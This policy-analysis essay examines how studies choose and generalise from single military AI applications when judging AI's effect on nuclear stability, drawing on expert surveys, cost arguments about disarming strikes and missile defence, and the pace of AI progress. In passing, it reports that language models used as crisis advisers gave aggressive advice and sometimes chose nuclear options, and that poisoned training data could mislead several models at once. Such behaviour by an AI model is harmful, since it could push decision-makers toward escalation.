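Johnson uses drone swarms and hypersonic weapons to illustrate how AI combined with non-nuclear weapons might cause escalation. He declines to give a "net assessment" of all the ways AI could affect stability. He deliberately looks for dangerous cases because he wants to identify the innovations that pose the greatest risks to nuclear stability, although he also describes some defensive uses. He adds that armed forces may not be able to field these systems soon.

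*A Stable Nuclear Future?* came out a few months before Chyba's essay and gives almost the opposite reason for choosing its subject. It covers autonomous systems and AI because scholars had studied their nuclear effects too little. Both descriptions could be accurate, since people can talk about a danger a lot without studying it.

Other writers choose an application for its relevance to current policy. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* reports on a Harvard group that studied AI in military bargaining and crisis diplomacy, and notes that states have already begun to use AI in diplomacy and decision-making. In *Deterring or Spiralling?*, written for the Dutch think tank HCSS (the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies), Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto (2025) picked AI and four other technologies for their bearing on nuclear operations. They mention that NATO already concentrates on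 three of the five.

### Five meanings of "representative"

Analysts might choose an application to represent AI because it is typical, has the largest consequences, is discussed most, can be studied using public information, or shows most clearly how AI could lead to nuclear use. One application is unlikely to meet all five criteria.

In *Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research* (2008), the political scientists Jason Seawright and John Gerring describe seven kinds of case: typical, diverse, extreme, deviant, influential, most similar and most different. Each label depends on how a case relates to a wider population or to other cases, so an analyst has to know something about the other AI applications before applying a label.

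A *typical* case is one that the general pattern explains well. Armed forces seem to use AI mostly for support work, so the most common kind of application is probably something like a program that schedules repairs. Few people would choose such a program to illustrate nuclear danger, and it is typical only if its effect on stability is close to the usual effect, which nobody has measured.

"Most consequential" can mean either of two of Seawright and Gerring's case types. An *extreme* case has an unusually high or low value on something the analyst cares about, such as harm to crisis stability. An *influential* case is one whose removal would change the overall finding. Suppose that, on an invented scale, nine applications each improve stability by 1 point and a tenth reduces it by 20. The average is −1.1 with the tenth application and +1 without it, so the tenth is both extreme and influential.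 If the other nine had each reduced stability by 5 points, the tenth would still be extreme but not influential, because the average would be negative with or without it.

Seawright and Gerring have no category for the most-discussed case, because attention is a fact about writers rather than the case, and different writers focus on different cases. OpenAI lists cyber operations, bioterrorism and autonomous weapons as the uses that have received significant attention in public debate about national security, but does not include Chyba's example. Popularity is still a fair reason to examine a use of AI. If many officials believe that AI will soon expose every mobile missile, it is useful to find out whether they are right.

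Convenience probably influences more choices than authors admit. Anyone can look up the orbits of satellites and the speed of a truck, so Fetter and Sankaran could calculate a lot about missile tracking. Researchers can put thousands of questions to a commercial language model, but not to a secret warning system. Seawright and Gerring accept that such practical limits affect which cases people study, but don't count them as a reason to think a case can stand for others.

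Gerring uses the term *pathway case* in a 2007 book for a case that shows a causal mechanism clearly. Satellite tracking is a good one because a reader can examine each step from finding a launcher to tempting its owner to fire early, and ask what would prevent it. This is the best justification for Chyba's choice of satellite tracking as an example, and a better one than the attention it had attracted.

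The remaining types need more than one case or an existing theory. *Diverse* cases cover the range of possible effects, and a *deviant* case is one that a theory fails to explain. *Most similar* cases are alike except in the feature the researcher is studying, while *most different* cases share little except that feature. Chyba's comparison of the same multiple-warhead missiles in silos and on submarines comes close to a most-similar pair and shows convincingly that deployment matters, but he does not compare his AI example with a similar case in this way.

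### What one application can establish

A single real case can prove that something is possible. The false alarm of 1983 showed that a warning system can mistake sunlight for missiles. A hypothetical case proves less, because its effect is possible only if every step is feasible. In Johnson's swarm scenario, an attack on radars could frighten a nuclear-armed state, but only if a large enough swarm could reach the radars.

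Analysts can also use one application as the worst case, provided they have compared it with the alternatives. Johnson thinks AI would do most damage to nuclear deterrence by combining autonomy with sensors that undermine confidence in second-strike forces. Ellison and colleagues think the most destabilising use by far is a "dead hand" system that automates retaliation. If they mean the same thing by "destabilising", at most one of them can be right. A policymaker who prepared only for Johnson's worst case would pay too little attention to automated retaliation.

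The third use of a single case is to test a theory where it is most likely or least likely to hold. The political scientist Harry Eckstein called these crucial cases in 1975. North Korea is the easy test for the theory that AI exposes mobile missiles, because it has a small territory and few launchers. If AI can't help an attacker there, it surely can't in Russia, but success against North Korea would be only weak evidence that AI would work against Russia. Chyba concentrates on Russia and China, which are the hard test. A convincing demonstration against them would be strong evidence for the theory, but a failure would not show whether AI can expose North Korea's missiles.

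One case cannot give an average or a net direction. The applications already described would each leave a different impression if a reader knew nothing else about AI:

| Application | What a reader might conclude about "AI" | Best reason to study it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding mobile missiles | AI tempts states to strike first | The mechanism is clear |
| Finding submarines | AI changes little, because sensors and the size of the ocean set the limits | It is a hard test of the claim that nothing can stay hidden |
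| Disguising missile launchers | AI protects the ability to retaliate | It contrasts with finding them |
| Checking missile warnings | AI prevents wars that would begin by mistake | The possible benefit is very large |
| Language models as advisers | AI gives unpredictable and sometimes aggressive advice | Outsiders can test it |
| Automated nuclear threats | AI makes disaster much more likely | It is an extreme case |
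| Uncrewed reconnaissance aircraft | AI calms crises, because nobody dies when one is shot down | It goes against the common expectation |
| Finding flaws in software | AI helps both intruders and the people who keep them out | Its direction depends on who acts first |
| Predicting repairs | AI has almost no effect | It is probably closest to the ordinary use |

Each conclusion has some support as a statement about its own application, but it is a mistake to extend it to AI as a whole. The table is also far from enough to show that the good and bad effects roughly cancel out, because the applications differ in how many states use them, how well they work and how much harm or good they could do.

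### Why dangerous applications attract more study

Suppose that 20 of 100 military applications of AI are dangerous and the other 80 are harmless or helpful. If researchers are ten times as likely to write about each dangerous application as about each of the others, about 71 percent of their studies will concern dangerous ones. Even if every study were accurate, someone who read them all would badly overestimate how dangerous the average application is. These figures are invented, but there are several reasons to expect a bias in this direction.

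One reason analysts choose a particular application is that it is dramatic. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* finds that the most prominent statements about AI and war tend to be extreme, and mentions Elon Musk's warning that AI could lead to a third world war. Ellison and colleagues call the discussion of new technology and nuclear weapons "both alarmist and unspecific", and blame images from the *Terminator* films. Ding and Dafoe complain that writers on military AI pay too much attention to autonomous weapons. Their history of electricity supports this complaint, because electricity disappointed people who expected it to produce decisive weapons.

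Some studies build the bias into their design. CGSR (2024), a research centre at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, reviewed the literature on emerging technologies and found that many studies seem to assume from the start that the technologies are dangerous. It adds that all new technologies are disruptive, usually in good ways as well as bad. van Hooft and colleagues, also at HCSS, state that they consider only uses that could undermine stability. That is a reasonable place to start for someone who wants to prevent nuclear war, but a study that leaves out all other uses cannot report, as a finding, that AI is mostly harmful. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise objects that arguments about AI's destabilising role have yet to go beyond the literature.

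A second bias comes from the Cold War. Analysts inherited worries about first strikes, false alarms and severed communications, and they look for ways AI could make each one worse. Ellison and colleagues derive all three of their routes to instability from the older literature on nuclear strategy. These worries are still reasonable, because the missiles and submarines are much the same. But applications with no Cold War precedent, such as faking a convincing video of a president announcing an attack, may get less attention.

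Secrecy has a less predictable effect, because it can hide a dangerous system or lead people to imagine one. Ellison and colleagues describe private meetings in which senior American officials, when asked, could not name a Chinese military AI system that was causing concern about stability. The officials may have known of secret systems they could not mention, but Ellison and colleagues prefer an explanation by Michael Brenes and William Hartung, who link inflated claims about AI to Silicon Valley companies that want to sell it to the Pentagon. Commercial interest could also encourage claims that AI improves stability, since a company selling missile-warning software would rather talk about the false alarms it might prevent.

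The errors people fear depend partly on their country's position. American and European writers often return to Petrov and the false alarm. Chyba cites the analyst Lora Saalman, who suggests that China wants quantum encryption partly to stop an enemy from inserting false data during an American first strike. Such data could cause a false alarm or hide a real attack. A state with a small arsenal has more reason than the United States to worry about a hidden attack, because it might lose nearly everything before it could respond. Its analysts may therefore choose a system that misses an attack as their example of AI in nuclear forces. Russia and China already object to American missile defence and precise conventional weapons, and may see AI as part of the same threat.

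The pair of countries an analyst studies matters for the same reason. Most of this literature is about the United States and either Russia or China. An analyst in Pakistan would probably begin with India, whose missiles could arrive much sooner.

### The case for one deep study

A detailed study of one application can show where it would fail, which a list of ten or twelve technologies cannot. Critics of single examples sometimes overlook this and write as if a longer list were always better. In the summary table of van Hooft and colleagues, the entry for satellites and other remote sensors includes the unqualified claim that AI-enabled detection of hidden and mobile launchers "undermines second-strike capabilities". That is reasonable for a table covering ten technologies, but Fetter and Sankaran needed a whole article, and MacDonald a whole thesis, to work out where such a system would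 fail.

A deep study of one application can also produce findings that apply elsewhere. The distinction between finding a target and destroying it helps in analyzing submarines and command bunkers as well as trucks. Experiments on flight simulators showed a habit of trusting machines that also matters among officers who watch for missiles. In both examples the mechanism carries over, but the size of the effect may not.

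Choosing one application is defensible, and often wise, if the author wants to understand how something works. It becomes a problem when the title or conclusion refers to AI in general. Chyba is fairly careful about this, since he says that the effects will vary before he gives his satellite example, though a hurried reader may remember only the example.

Another complaint is that studies of a single technology miss its interactions with others. CGSR points out that military planners have to deal with many technologies at once. Chyba meets this objection better than most because he considers satellite tracking together with hypersonic weapons, cyberattacks and anti-satellite weapons. Combining them makes his example more realistic, but it also makes it harder to say how much of the danger comes from AI.

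### Surveys of experts

One alternative is to ask specialists about many technologies at once. Ellison and colleagues surveyed 25 experts on strategic stability, deterrence and disarmament from Europe, North America, South Asia, East Asia and South Africa. The experts scored five technologies from 1 to 5 for their impact on stability through each of eight military tasks. The results for AI varied widely:

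| Military task | Experts who gave AI a 4 or 5 |
|---|---|
| Disrupting an enemy's targeting and analysis | 66% |
| Deceiving an enemy's sensors and analysts | 52% |
| Disrupting communications | 42% |
| Delegating the authority to launch | 42% |
| Concealing forces | 28% |
| Carrying out a disarming first strike | 24% |
| Carrying out a surprise attack | 19% |
| Protecting forces | 19% |

An analyst who used first strikes to represent AI as a whole would report that only a quarter of experts expected a large effect, while one who used the disruption of targeting would report two-thirds. This is good evidence that the choice of application matters, even among experts.

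The exact figures are less reliable. No whole number of people out of 25 comes to 19 percent, but 4 out of 21 does, and the other percentages for AI also fit 21 answers. A few experts probably skipped the AI questions. If so, the gap between 19 and 24 percent is one person, while the gap between 19 and 66 percent is about ten.

The survey also measured the size of the impact but not its direction. A high score for concealing forces could mean that AI will help states hide their missiles, which is stabilising, or that it will make hiding them harder. Ellison and colleagues conclude that emerging technologies will harm stability, but that conclusion must rest on their arguments and reading, not on the scores. The questions treat technologies that work together as separate. For first strikes, 62 percent of experts gave a high score to space technology and only 24 percent to AI, but an expert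 worried about satellites that use AI to find launchers might have put the whole danger under "space".

Favaro, Renic and Kühn (2022), in *Negative Multiplicity*, did ask about direction. In autumn 2021 they gave 30 experts a questionnaire about twelve technologies, with 54 questions on each. Many questions came in pairs, so that an expert could score from 0 to 5 how far a technology would strengthen something and, separately, how far it would weaken it. The experts could skip technologies they did not feel able to judge. Four of the twelve were uses of AI:

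- AI for intelligence, surveillance and command would strengthen both arms race stability and crisis stability.
- AI for weapons, for cyber operations and for information warfare would each weaken both.

The experts expected all four to weaken humanitarian principles, such as the protection of civilians in war. They thought the twelve technologies would do harm on average, and that AI-enhanced information warfare and anti-satellite weapons would be especially bad for crisis stability.

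This is probably the most direct evidence that specialists expect AI's effect to change direction between applications. An analyst who picked one of the four uses at random would have a three in four chance of concluding that AI is destabilising. But even these categories are broad. The first includes early warning, intelligence analysis and software that recommends courses of action to commanders. Early warning might prevent an accidental war, while intelligence analysis might locate a rival's missiles. The favourable result for this category may therefore be an average of a very good use and a very bad one, or the experts may have thought only of the good one.

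Expert forecasts also have a mixed record. Favaro and colleagues cite a review which found that predictions made in the 1990s about military technology in 2020 were fairly accurate overall, but less so for technologies that gather and process information. They also cite research finding that experts predicted progress in AI poorly. Their own experts answered before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and a year before the release of ChatGPT. The questions on stability covered only US relations with Russia and China.

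### Grouping applications by what they do

Favaro (2021), in *Emerging technologies and nuclear stability*, criticises both ways of avoiding detail. Some people treat new technologies as a single abstract risk, and others rely on individual cases that "supposedly represent the entire category". She used expert assessments and machine learning to sort ten technologies into four groups according to how they might affect a crisis:

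- *Distort*: fake video and audio, and the jamming or deception of satellites.
- *Compress*: technologies that leave less time for decisions, including AI-powered cyber operations, swarms and hypersonic missiles.
- *Thwart*: lasers and other directed-energy weapons that could blunt a nuclear attack.
- *Illuminate*: AI and small satellites that give leaders more accurate information.

AI appears in three of the four groups, which is a good reason not to treat it as one thing. The first group worried the experts most. That fits the later finding about information warfare, though the two studies are only partly independent because Favaro led both and used similar methods. In the HCSS survey, too, about half the experts expected AI to have a large impact through deception. Neither Chyba nor Johnson made deception his main example, so the habit of choosing familiar cases may have done the most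 harm here.

Favaro sees the last group, AI and small satellites used for surveillance, as an opportunity to make crises safer. Chyba considers almost exactly the same combination dangerous. Favaro is thinking of leaders who need to know what is happening, while Chyba is thinking of the state whose missiles those leaders can now see. The same photographs could reassure one government and frighten another. Favaro proposes that nuclear-armed states promise not to attack each other's command systems, which would protect the leaders' information but do nothing for a state that fears for its mobile missiles.

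Grouping by function stops people from assuming that everything called AI behaves alike, but applications in the same group can still have opposite effects if they threaten some states and help others. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, partly avoids this problem by asking three questions that apply across applications: what role humans play, whether the AI system could become a single point of failure, and whether it favours attack or defence. A warning program that merges satellite and radar data would raise the second concern, while launcher-tracking software would raise the third. Analysts can ask all three questions about any application, including those not yet invented.

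### Stages and whole populations

Van Hooft and colleagues assess how easily a technology can reach the battlefield, not how much it would affect stability once there. They divide the process into four stages. *Production* means having the materials, knowledge and test sites to make the technology, and *proliferation* means its spread from one country to another. *Deployment* depends on physical requirements such as launch platforms and bases, and *employment* on non-physical ones such as training, military doctrine and moral objections. The team scored ten technologies as low, medium or high at each stage, using published sources, interviews and internal discussion. An outside specialist then reviewed each result.

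AI scored low for production, medium for proliferation and deployment, and low for employment, where a low score means the stage is difficult. In this assessment, the kinds of AI that matter for strategic stability are hard to build and hard for armed forces to absorb. Remote sensing scored medium at the first three stages and high for employment. Satellite tracking needs both technologies, so whichever is harder at each stage would presumably hold it back.

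The method is useful for deciding where to intervene. If a technology is hard to produce but spreads easily, for example, governments should concentrate on the few producers. The method is of little use for understanding effects, because AI, autonomous weapons and anti-satellite weapons all received identical scores although they threaten stability in different ways. Some of the criteria also fit AI badly. A medium score for proliferation describes a physical product that inspectors could detect in transit, which is true of chips but not of software. The scores date from February 2022, and the one for production may be the most out of date.

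The most ambitious alternative is to code a whole population of technologies, as Vaynman and Volpe did in their study of arms control. A researcher with a full set of cases can look for general patterns and see how unusual any one case is. This is hard to do for AI and strategic stability because the outcomes are mostly unknown. Vaynman and Volpe knew whether states had reached agreements, but almost no application of AI can yet be judged by its effect in a nuclear crisis. Researchers also have no agreed list of applications. One might count image analysis as a single application, while another might count the analysis of images of launchers, submarines, airfields and bomb damage as four. If those four were mostly harmful, the second researcher would find AI more dangerous without having any new evidence.

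### How to choose and report a case

These methods work best together. A survey or a grouping can suggest which applications deserve close study, and the close study can check whether the experts were right. An analyst with time for only one or two applications can still avoid most of the mistakes:

1. State the question, including which states and forces it concerns and over what period. "Could AI threaten Chinese mobile missiles by 2040?" is a question that one case can help answer.
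2. List the candidate applications before choosing. The list should include some that are dull and some that might make war less likely.
3. Say which meaning of "representative" the choice relies on, and give evidence for it. A claim to have found the worst case needs a comparison with at least one rival.
4. Write down in advance what result would count against the expected conclusion.
5. Follow the application step by step from the software to a decision about nuclear weapons, and identify the weakest step.
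6. Add a second application that seems likely to have the opposite effect, even if there is room for only a page on it.
7. Name the application, and not just AI, in the title and the conclusion.

Satellite tracking would easily pass the third step as a case that shows a mechanism, but not as a typical use of AI. At the fifth step, the analyst would find that the weakest link is probably the strike, not the software. Missile warning would make a good second case because it also uses AI to interpret satellite data, yet it could give leaders a reason to wait. If the two studies reached opposite conclusions, the likely reason would be that one system tracks the weapons a rival needs for retaliation, while the other detects an attack.

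## Judging AI as a whole from its separate applications

A state that uses AI to track missiles will probably use it for missile warning too, and its rivals will face both. Separate studies of the two could each be accurate and still give a poor estimate of their joint effect, because one application can change another's effect. A shared cause, such as a general lead in AI, could also improve many applications at once.

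### Why the effects do not simply add

Suppose a country could retaliate by firing its silo missiles on warning, by launching mobile missiles, or by firing missiles from submarines. An attacker avoids retaliation only by blocking all three. The following figures are illustrative and treat the attacker's three attempts as independent.

| Chance of disabling silos, mobile missiles and submarines | Chance of disabling all three |
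|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50% | 12.5% |
| 90%, 50%, 50% | 22.5% |
| 90%, 90%, 50% | 40.5% |
| 90%, 90%, 90% | 72.9% |
| 90%, 90%, 1% | 0.8% |

If three analysts each studied one improvement from 50 to 90 percent, each would find that it raises the attacker's chances by 10 percentage points. Their results add up to 30 points, but the three improvements together raise the chances by about 60. The last row shows the opposite mistake, because progress against the other two forces hardly matters if the submarines are almost impossible to find.

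Applications can also interact through the way states respond to them. A false alarm from warning software does little harm if the state waits for explosions before it retaliates. But if the state comes to fear that a rival's software can track its mobile missiles, it may adopt launch on warning, and then the same false alarm could start a war. The tracking software has made the warning software's errors more dangerous, even though the warning software is no worse than before.

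### Satellites, fast missiles and machine speed

Chyba considers such a combination. Surveillance satellites threaten a rival's mobile missiles, and hypersonic weapons are fast and accurate enough to hit a launcher before the satellites lose track of it. Other weapons can blind the satellites or cut them off from their commanders. Each side also has to act at machine speed to keep up with the other.

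In a conventional war, states would use many of these capabilities for reasons unrelated to a nuclear first strike. Two of the scenarios Chyba discusses show what could go wrong. In one, taken from Acton, China attacks American early-warning satellites so that its conventional missiles can get past American defences in East Asia. The United States might think China is blinding it before a nuclear attack. In the other, American hypersonic weapons are flying towards China. Dean Wilkening, a defence analyst at Johns Hopkins University, thinks their manoeuvrability would hide their targets until the last few minutes. China might therefore launch nuclear missiles before the weapons landed, even if the United States was aiming only at conventional forces. If both scenarios happened in the same week, each side would have reason to fear a nuclear attack even though neither had ordered one.

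AI sorts the images and speeds up the decisions here, but the missiles and anti-satellite weapons would exist without it. When AI and the weapons multiply each other's effects, there is no single correct way to say how much of the danger comes from AI, just as there is no way to say how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width.

### Does this meet the criteria for a normal accident?

Chyba thinks this situation seems almost designed to meet the two criteria of normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed in the 1980s. The first is *interactive complexity*, which lets small faults combine into serious failures that nobody foresaw. The second is *tight coupling*, which leaves people too little time to intervene.

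The usual ways of making a system more reliable may not prevent such failures and can make them worse. A backup sensor, for instance, is one more part that can send a confusing signal.

Chyba's combination clearly has interactive complexity. Rival states design their satellites, weapons and software separately and in secret, so no engineer has a diagram of the whole. Even much simpler systems have surprised their operators. In 1967 a solar flare disabled American warning radars, and for a time the leadership took it for Soviet jamming, according to Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*

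Tight coupling depends more on how states set up their forces. A president can wait, even though software acts within seconds. In 1980 Zbigniew Brzezinski, the US national security adviser, was told in the middle of the night that hundreds of missiles were coming. A minute before he planned to telephone President Carter, he learned in a second call that it was a false alarm. US policy has also built in some slack. An official said in 1997 that the United States would confirm actual detonations before retaliating.

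Launch on warning removes most of this slack. Lowther and McGiffin propose that AI direct American nuclear forces according to decisions made in advance. This would remove nearly all of the slack, so their proposal meets both criteria. Satellite tracking and hypersonic weapons meet them only if they frighten a state into giving up its time to wait.

The theory can be used to identify dangerous systems but not to predict how often they will fail. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz observes that people's estimates of the risk depend on how they explain the absence of accidental nuclear war so far. Those who credit luck will see any added complexity as inherently risky, while those who credit planning and training will think the risk manageable. The Cold War record is compatible with both views.

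### What the applications have in common

In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, Bracken (2026) expects the world to become more dangerous over the next 15 years, whatever policies particular countries adopt. One of his reasons is that AI connects many of the new military technologies. Bracken, an emeritus professor at Yale, compares this with car insurance. An insurer can combine location and speed data from a phone app to work out how a customer drives after an hour in a pub, or whether a teenager is driving. Armed forces can similarly combine data from satellites, drones and hacked phones to track a moving target.

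Bracken also thinks AI's consequences are so wide-ranging that it is better to study specific applications. That is consistent with his warning, but the connections show that AI is dangerous overall only if there is also some reason why they would usually make things worse.

Secrecy is the most convincing candidate. If a state secretly improves its software for finding missiles, its rivals may suspect as much and prepare for the worst. If it secretly improves its warning system, its rivals are a little safer but don't know it, so they have no reason to relax. But secrecy matters more for some applications than for others. In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* (2026), an 80,000 Hours podcast, Winter-Levy points out that the United States could get much better at analysing data it already collects without any outward sign. Rivals would notice if it filled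 the ocean with sensors or built a huge missile defence.

The effect of speed on stability depends on the application. A faster warning system gives its owner more time without taking any from a rival, but a faster attack leaves the defender with less.

Opaque reasoning is a drawback in a warning system, where an error that nobody can explain might start a war. But it could be a safeguard when a leader is considering a first strike, because the leader has more reason to doubt a system that is harder to inspect. Lalwani, a former White House technology official, asks whether a president would believe an AI system that reported the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon.

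Reliance on the same few models would make errors more likely to coincide. Suppose two analysts check every alarm, and each wrongly confirms one false alarm in 100. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about one false alarm in 10,000. If they rely on the same model and it misleads them both, they could both be wrong about one in 100. Buying models from different companies might not fully solve this. Pimpale notes that many AI developers collect training text from the same sources, so an adversary who planted misleading data there could affect several models. Developers also train models on each other's output. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of trying to copy its model Claude in this way.

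Governments don't reveal how far their nuclear forces depend on shared models, and today's models behave differently from one another. In the tests by Jensen and colleagues, one model chose nuclear options almost three times as often as another. Shared models are therefore a good reason to examine a state's systems together, but they don't make AI destabilising in general. Of these four common features, only secrecy is fairly consistently destabilising.

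### A lead in everything at once

A large overall lead in AI would be a more powerful common cause. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that by the mid-2030s such a lead could make a disarming strike feasible. Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, lists six things an attacker would have to do at the same time:

- prevent the defender from launching on warning, or strike too fast for it to do so;
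- find and destroy its submarines;
- find and destroy its mobile launchers;
- destroy its silos;
- intercept any missiles that survive;
- overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

Pimpale thinks cost, rather than physics, has been the main obstacle to meeting these requirements on the necessary scale. The *cost-exchange ratio* compares what one side spends on a weapon with what the other must spend to neutralise it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the attacker has the cost advantage. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the missile's price stayed the same, that advantage would shift to the defender.

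Most of the savings would come from office work, so the argument does not depend on better robots. Two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, devote 28 to 48 percent of their spending to research and development and another 21 to 22 percent to administration and sales. Star trackers, which measure the direction a satellite is facing, can cost over $100,000, although the parts may cost only a few thousand.

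One satellite constellation could also meet more than one requirement. Radar satellites could search for both mobile launchers and the wakes of submarines. Other satellites could carry lidar, which measures distance with pulses of light and might detect even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface. Underwater drones would then follow the submarines, and missile defence would intercept missiles fired by any that the search missed.

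The search for submarines is a weak part of this plan. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that a slow submarine 100 metres down makes no waves that a radar satellite could detect. Lidar can't penetrate clouds or sea ice. Pimpale suggests that the attacker could wait for good weather, but the sky would have to be clear over every submarine at once unless drones tracked the ones already found.

### Can AI make missile defence work?

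The United States has 44 interceptors to defend its territory against long-range missiles, each with a 55 percent chance of success. Firing four at one warhead gives about a 96 percent chance of stopping it (1 − 0.45⁴). At four per warhead, the 44 interceptors are enough for 11 warheads, and the chance of stopping all 11 is only about 63 percent, even if each attempt is independent. A single surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

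AI could help missile defences predict a missile's path and tell warheads from decoys. It might also help engineers design lighter interceptors. But Winter-Levy thinks the limits are severe. The software would need reliable data about enemy decoys, and the enemy can hide or falsify that data during its missile tests. Decoys are often much cheaper than interceptors, and an enemy could avoid missile defences by using an underwater drone or smuggling in a bomb.

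Pimpale's solution is to put interceptors in orbit, where they could hit a missile while its engine was still burning and before it released any warheads or decoys. But each one is within reach of a given launch site for only part of its orbit. Pimpale assumes that stopping one missile requires about 10,000 interceptors in orbit, and that stopping ten from the same place requires 100,000. The estimated cost is about $20 billion, and it depends heavily on two assumptions about price:

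| | Pimpale's assumptions | Today's launch price and the 1988 estimate for a similar interceptor, adjusted for inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Launching one 1,000 kg interceptor | $100,000 | $1.6 million |
| Building it | $100,000 | $0.9–1.5 million |
| Total for 100,000 | $20 billion | About $250–310 billion |

More than half of the saving comes from cheaper rockets, which Pimpale expects from reusable launch vehicles, not from AI. A rival could build such rockets too. Pimpale estimates that a submarine carries 10 to 20 missiles, so the larger submarines could fire up to ten more than this system is designed to stop. Cheaper ground-based interceptors would have to stop the rest, and Pimpale expects their price to fall from $70 million to about $3 million.

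Winter-Levy cites a figure of around $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a defence that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. That is 175 times Pimpale's $20 billion, which covers only the construction of one layer rather than a whole system for two decades. The two figures are therefore not directly comparable, but they also reflect very different expectations about how far costs can fall.

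### Whether defenders can keep up

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think AI will probably not end nuclear deterrence. An attacker would have to defeat every part of the deterrent, including submarines, mobile launchers and silos, at almost the same moment, and could never rehearse the attack. Disabling the command system might not prevent retaliation either. The American system has more than 150 parts, and British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister that may order retaliation if Britain has been destroyed.

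In the illustrative figures for three forces, an attacker with a 90 percent chance of success against each force still faces a 27 percent chance of retaliation. But that calculation treats the three attempts as independent. If a single AI breakthrough made all three succeed or fail together, the attacker's chance of avoiding retaliation would be 90 percent instead of 73. Such a breakthrough seems unlikely, because finding a submarine and destroying a silo are such different problems. Cheap engineering, which Pimpale's argument relies on, is a more plausible common cause.

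Strategists also disagree about how many weapons have to survive. Many academics hold that even if a strike destroyed 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons, the rest could devastate the attacker. The US government has long favoured "damage limitation", on the grounds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A president who took the second view might attack with imperfect information, which would make Pimpale's scenario easier to reach.

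Winter-Levy says the central question is whether progress in AI turns into military advantage faster than the threatened states can adapt, and Pimpale likewise emphasises how quickly the attacker can deploy its systems. Pimpale expects the leader in AI to stay ahead because its AI would find answers to each countermeasure faster than the defender could invent new ones. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect the defender to keep up because many countermeasures are cheap and simple, such as putting netting over roads. The disagreement is therefore about whether a lead in AI would become a lead in working hardware before the other side could respond.

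By some of Pimpale's own estimates, this premise looks hard to meet. The necessary systems would take two to five years to build, but the American lead over China is only about seven months. Unless the lead grew, China would have equally good AI long before the United States had finished building them. Pimpale thinks the lead could grow, because AI will help develop better AI and governments may stop research secrets from leaking. Mass production is another large uncertainty, since factories rely on practical knowledge that nobody has written down.

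Other estimates favour the attacker. Even with advanced AI, new submarines would take at least five to seven years to enter service, while satellites could take as little as one or two. A defender could cover its roads within months, but would probably be too late if it needed quieter submarines. Countries that rely entirely on submarines, such as Britain, therefore have more reason to worry about a sudden advance in submarine detection than countries with several kinds of nuclear force.

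Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, leave open the disputed question of whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, would break nuclear deterrence. They argue that if deterrence survives, the first country to build AGI will not "rule the world", and that if it breaks, everyone is in serious danger, whoever builds AGI first. They point out that nuclear weapons are old technology that nobody can hack directly, and that physics limits how far a submarine's noise carries through the sea, but they also warn against underrating AI.

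The main worry is that a country afraid for its nuclear deterrent might let more people order a launch, or build a system that fires automatically unless somebody cancels it at regular intervals. Even if deterrence between nuclear powers held, a country with AGI could fight and win proxy wars with little risk to itself. Wars might then become more common without nuclear war becoming much more likely.

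A rival might also attack the AI projects themselves. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that winning a race to AGI would bring complete domination, but argue that states that believed it would could start a war to stop a rival from winning. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes a related proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang for "mutually-assured AI malfunction", in which the threat of sabotage would deter each side from trying to dominate the other through AI.

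Sabotaging data centres by hacking might stay below the level of war, but striking them with missiles would be much more dangerous. Many American data centres are in northern Virginia, close to Washington, and Pimpale warns that a conventional strike on them could look like the start of a nuclear attack on the government. This is the clearest case of a danger that judging AI one military application at a time would miss, because the targeted data centre might be training a model with no military use yet.

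### What faster progress changes

Experts have badly underestimated the pace of AI in at least one field. In a 2017 survey, they predicted on average that machines would do mathematical research in about 45 years. Even the shortest forecasts, of about 15 years, were too long. AI has since solved famous open problems, and in June 2026 Pimpale was already citing mathematical discoveries by OpenAI.

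Mathematics was a favourable case, however. A computer can check a proof, and nobody is trying to make the proof fail. An attacker can't check a plan for a first strike in advance, and the defender is working to defeat it. Progress in mathematics is better evidence that AI can do the engineering calculations in Pimpale's argument than that it can find submarines. How much faster progress matters for stability depends on what each reassuring argument relied on:

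| Reason for thinking deterrence is safe | What it depends on | Does faster AI weaken it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can sort so many satellite images | Slow progress in AI | Yes |
| Underwater drones cannot follow a submarine by themselves | AI, batteries and communications | Partly |
| Interceptors and radar satellites cost too much | Design and manufacturing costs | Partly, and more for design |
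| Armed forces will not quickly trust software with nuclear tasks | Slow military adoption | Only indirectly |
| Nobody can rehearse a disarming strike | Secrecy and the defender's reactions | Hardly |
| A deep, slow submarine leaves almost no trace | Physics | Hardly |

Horowitz accepts that his doubts about AI-aided tracking assume a certain pace of progress in algorithms and in technologies such as batteries. If they advance faster than most experts expect, he would consider the risk from tracking greater. Faster progress could reduce the risk of accidents, though, because algorithms would become reliable sooner. He thinks the most dangerous situation is when militaries are enthusiastic enough to deploy a system that still has serious faults. Fast progress could therefore shorten the period when accidents are most likely, but also make a first strike look possible sooner.

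Slow military adoption is a less dependable safeguard than it seems, because it delays the defender as well as the attacker, and its effect depends on which side is slower. Winter-Levy expects testing, doctrine and bureaucracy to delay any attacker, even if the technology changed overnight. But the defender also has to change its routines, and the Soviet navy was slow to do so when American submarines learned to follow Soviet ones.

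The attacker would have the greatest advantage where it needed only better software, because its rivals might not notice the improvement.
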